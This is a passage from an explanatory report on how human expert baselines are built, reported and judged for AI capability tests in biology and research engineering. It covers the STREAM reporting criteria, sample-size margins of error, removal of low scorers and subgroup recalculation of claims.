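The method hardly affects short tasks but makes a 16-hour task look only slightly longer than an eight-hour one. A model that completes the 16-hour task would get credit for less than six hours of human work, so it would look less capable than it is. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and are less confident about the lengths of their longer tasks, on which people often succeeded less than half the time. They add that the bias may also lead them to underestimate how fast models are improving.

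Lucky guesses also shorten the estimates. If a third of people solve a task by guessing correctly after an hour, its recorded length is one hour, although someone who kept trying until they succeeded would need three hours on average.

METR used a different method for its seven research engineering tasks. It gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, then set the standard for models at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Failed attempts therefore lower the standard instead of being left out. This works only when partial success earns a meaningful score. For pass-or-fail tasks, an evaluator could record an unfinished attempt as "more than eight hours" and use survival analysis, a statistical method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. People who quit out of boredom would still distort the result, so the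 evaluator needs to record why each attempt stopped.

### Removing low scores afterwards

Evaluators are most tempted to change whose scores count after they see the results. If three of 12 virologists did terribly, an evaluator may conclude that they weren't real experts and exclude them. If scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 15 points, removing the lowest three raises the average by about 6 points and the 80th percentile by about 3, even when all 12 were equally qualified.

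If an evaluator counts only the recruits who score well on the test, the baseline rises and the model looks safer, which is convenient for a company that wants to release it. The reasoning is also circular, because the evaluator uses the test to choose the experts whose scores are then used to interpret it. Cooke's method avoids this circularity by scoring people on separate questions, with a scoring rule that the analyst chooses in advance.

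Some removals are legitimate, such as when a baseliner lied about a degree, used a forbidden AI tool, or clicked through a two-hour test in four minutes. The evaluator should write down the rules for removal beforehand and apply them to high scorers as strictly as to low ones, since someone who secretly used an AI model is more likely to score near the top.

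## Reporting an expert sample and judging one

Outsiders can judge an expert baseline only from what the evaluator publishes, even if the evaluator chose the right experts and scored them sensibly. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what a company should disclose about the people who took a test. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

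### What STREAM requires

Three of STREAM's 28 criteria apply to a human baseline. A company's report earns half a point on each criterion if it contains a minimum set of facts, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details.

| Criterion | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number, their specific fields, and their education or relevant professional experience | How the evaluator recruited them, and anything about recruitment that probably biased the sample |
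| Their scores | An average or another suitable summary | A margin of error, a reason for any summary that differs from the one used for the model, and any important differences between the human test and the AI's |
| The conditions | The time allowed, and resources such as internet access | The incentives, the time people actually spent, and any problems such as poor motivation |

The company's own report has to include these facts, even if somebody else ran the baseline. A company doesn't comply if it uses SecureBio's virology test and refers readers to SecureBio for details of the virologists.

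McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample text about 15 invented experts to show what a full answer looks like. The scores are also invented, so they can't be cited as a real baseline. The group consists of six microbiologists, four synthetic biologists, three biochemists and two virologists, all with PhDs, and their average score is 62%. They were recruited through an existing expert network, referrals and direct approaches to authors. They have eight hours and earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for a high score. The sample text also includes the limitations that 13 of the 15 work in the United States and that few have direct experience of developing weapons.

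Readers can spot a problem with specialty match from a few sentences like these. The invented microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions about delivery. A model that scored 65% on every type of question would beat the whole group's average but not the microbiologists' average on their own subject.

The sample text omits the date of each person's most recent practical work, and STREAM doesn't require it. Its minimum allows either education or experience. "Twelve virologists with PhDs averaged 36% in two hours with internet access" would meet the minimum for all three criteria, even if none had worked at a bench in the past ten years. An evaluator who follows STREAM should also report that date and the number of people who declined to take part.

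STREAM also assesses only the reporting. A company that recruits the wrong experts and describes them fully can earn full marks, but readers can at least see that they were the wrong experts.

A company that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. It may cite cost, legal constraints or safety, or argue that human scores would be uninformative because weaker models already far exceed the experts. That last reason will apply to more tests as models improve. It is risky if those experts were a poor match for the questions, because the company would then be dropping a comparison it never made properly.

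Evaluators without an expert baseline can compare a new model with older ones, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks only slightly more capable than the last even as they all become worrying. SecureBio found that an unreleased model scored higher on the virology test than any other model it had tested, but readers need the virologists' scores to judge what that lead means.

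### What companies and governments have published

According to Gupta and colleagues, no single model report has satisfied STREAM's criteria. The test is demanding because McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28 criteria.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, so the companies could improve their reports by copying each other. Example questions and the exact test conditions were among the weakest areas in all three.

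The differences are larger across the whole industry. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists numerical results with human baselines for Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no chemical or biological testing for DeepSeek's R1.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Astra falls short of STREAM's minimum because it doesn't give the fields of the 12 people who took TroubleshootingBench. STREAM would also require OpenAI to explain why it compares the model's score with the experts' 80th percentile instead of their average.

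Official guidance on human comparisons is more general. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2025 guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to support using expert performance as a threshold and giving baseliners enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives. Gupta and colleagues take from NIST the principle that an evaluation should mimic the conditions in which people would use the model. For a baseline, that presumably means giving experts the software and reference works they would have when advising someone.

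The UK's AISI has issued guidelines on elicitation, or getting the best performance out of a model. For standards on human baselines, McCaslin and colleagues point to academic work instead. By their account of the two governments' guidance, an evaluator who wants a checklist for describing experts will get more help from STREAM than from either.

### Three baselines checked against STREAM

STREAM covers only question-based tests in chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI research. Its criteria for human baselines fit METR's software tasks and TasteVal's research tasks well enough for a comparison. Dashes in the table mark unrated items.

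| STREAM item | SecureBio's virology test | METR's contractors | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | – | Stated | Stated |
| Fields, and education or experience | Stated | Stated | Partly stated: related research experience and some recent employers, but no degrees or years |
| Recruiting channel | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| Summary of results | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Margin of error for the human result | – | Not part of the interval for AI time horizons | Missing |
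| Differences from the AI's test | Stated: question sets matched to each person | Stated: 21 of 169 tasks have only an estimated human time | Stated |
| Resources | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Time | – | Stated | Stated: 120 hours allowed, median of 67 worked |
| Incentives | – | Stated | Partly stated: hourly pay, with no mention of bonuses |

METR's contractors have been criticized much more harshly than TasteVal's experts, partly because METR published its pay scheme and Kwa and colleagues acknowledged its faults. Jaffe and Sherburn don't describe how TasteVal's 24 experts were recruited, so nobody can criticize their recruitment in the same way. If most were acquaintances of the researchers, the sample could have the same weaknesses as METR's.

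Jaffe and Sherburn give unusual detail about how people coped with the format. Participants had to describe each experiment in writing, and an AI monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague or too detailed. The best human runs proposed about 49 experiments each, of which the monitor rejected between five and six. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 per run and averaged one rejection every two runs. Three-quarters of the human rejections were for vagueness, and the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, so the experts were probably still learning the format at the start.

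Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider this clear evidence that the setup held people back, because rejected proposals used none of the computing budget. Their reply is fair, since no human run reached the time limit either. Readers can assess this argument only because the paper reports the rejection counts.

### How much twelve experts can establish

Suppose 12 experts average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If they are a random sample of their field, the margin of error around their average is:

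margin = *t* × *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of people, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is a multiplier from statistical tables that is larger for small groups. For 12 people and a 95% interval, *t* is 2.20, so the margin is 2.20 × 15 / √12 = 9.5 points. The field's true average could plausibly be from 30.5% to 49.5%, so a model that scores 45% may not have beaten it, even though it beat the average of these 12 people.

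| Experts | *t* | Margin on either side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 37.3 points |
| 6 | 2.57 | 15.7 points |
| 12 | 2.20 | 9.5 points |
| 24 | 2.07 | 6.3 points |
| 48 | 2.01 | 4.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many experts. With only three experts, the average is almost useless unless the model's lead is very large.

An 80th percentile, which OpenAI uses for several thresholds, is harder to estimate than an average. With 12 people and the same standard deviation, the margin of error is roughly 12 points. There is a 7% chance (0.8^12) that none of the 12 is in the top fifth of the field.

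OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench could then correspond to a true 80th percentile between about 24% and 48%. Astra's raw score of 48.4% is at the top edge of that range, so its lead over strong scientists is less secure than the 12-point gap suggests. Its score of 63.5%, which counts refusals as successes, is well above the range. The experts' scores may have varied by more or less than 15 points, which a published standard deviation would show.

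These margins account for chance in who joined, but not for bias from recruiting or refusals. They also assume that the experts are independent. If 12 people from a few laboratories provide only as much information as six independent experts, the margin rises from 9.5 points to around 16.

### Recalculating a claim

A reader who has the individual scores can check whether a claim depends on who was in the sample. In this invented example, a model scores 46% and 12 experts average 38% on the same questions, so the evaluator announces that the model outperforms experts. The experts' scores, in percent, are:

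| Recruiting channel | Specialty matches the test | Specialty doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 38, 44 | 20, 24, 28, 32 |
| Referral | 44, 50, 52, 60 | 30, 34 |

The reader can recalculate the comparison for the matched specialists, for each channel and for the top scorers:

| Experts counted | People | Average | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 | 38% | 8 points ahead |
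| Matched specialists | 6 | 48% | 2 points behind |
| Agency recruits | 6 | 31% | 15 points ahead |
| Referrals | 6 | 45% | 1 point ahead |
| Top three scorers | 3 | 54% | 8 points behind |

The results don't support the evaluator's claim, because the model's lead came from including people in the baseline whose specialties didn't fit the test. The matched specialists' average has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the model may be slightly better or slightly worse than they are. A fair conclusion is that it performs about as well as specialists on these questions, which could still be worrying.

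The difference between channels may be partly explained by the referrals including twice as many matched specialists. Among matched specialists alone, agency recruits average 41% and referrals 51.5%. That suggests the channel matters too, but only two of those specialists came from the agency.

Checking the top scorers helps distinguish "better than a typical expert" from "better than the best experts". But their scores exaggerate the best experts' skill, because the top three in any group of 12 are partly lucky. If the test is long enough, the reader can correct for this by picking the top scorers using half the questions and taking their average from the other half.

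Someone who tries enough subgroups will eventually find one that beats the model, so it is best to choose the checks before looking at the scores. Specialty match should usually come first because it is obviously related to the ability to answer the questions, and in this example it changes the conclusion.

Most readers won't have individual scores, but evaluators can publish the subgroup averages. Even without those, a reader can estimate how large an error would overturn the claim. One unsuitable expert could account for a two-point lead, but not for Claude Mythos Preview's 35-point lead on the virology test.

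### When a report says only "PhD-level experts"

If a company reports that its model "outperformed PhD-level experts" and gives no other details, readers can conclude only that the model scored higher than some group of educated people on that test. The group may not have included virologists, and some members may not have had doctorates, since "PhD-level" could include advanced students, whom Gupta and colleagues accepted as technical graders. The group might also have been three people from another field who had 20 minutes and no internet access.

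Failing to state the experts' field is probably the most serious omission. On GPQA, specialists scored nearly twice as high as skilled people from other fields, and "PhD-level experts" could describe either group.

A low score for the model is no easier to interpret, because the unnamed experts may have been exceptionally good. Evaluators can still use the baseline to compare models with each other, but they could use any fixed number for that.

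An outsider who can question the company should ask how many people took the test, what they work on, when they last did that work themselves, and how the company found them. The answers would fit in two or three sentences. If the company is using the comparison to justify weaker safeguards, it should have to give these answers before anyone accepts the argument.

### When participants must stay anonymous

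Some experts have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially people who have worked on weapons for a government. STREAM lets companies omit details that would probably identify individual graders, and the same exception makes sense for baseliners. STREAM suggests giving other sensitive information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

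Leaving out names may not keep participants anonymous in a small group. If a report describes one participant as a virologist with 28 years' experience, a military background and a seat on an oversight committee, colleagues may recognise the person. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting each characteristic separately for the whole group and using broad ranges for experience. Subgroup averages can also reveal an individual's score if the subgroup has only one member.

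An evaluator could write something like this invented statement:

"Twelve people took the test. All had carried out at least two of the procedures it covers within the past two years. We recruited seven through a professional society and five through referrals. We are withholding their names and employers. A government institute checked all 12 records against our entry rule and confirmed that we removed nobody after seeing the scores."

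The last sentence matters most for readers' trust because it specifies what the institute checked. If the institute confirmed only that the participants were "suitably qualified", readers would have to trust its idea of an expert instead of the company's. The institute should also check the subgroup results if the company can't publish them, and state whether the model's lead holds among the matched specialists.

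Without an independent check, the evaluator can still publish how many people took part, their broad fields, their recent work and how they were recruited. An evaluator who withholds these details too and refers only to "leading experts who cannot be named" tells readers no more than one who writes "PhD-level experts".
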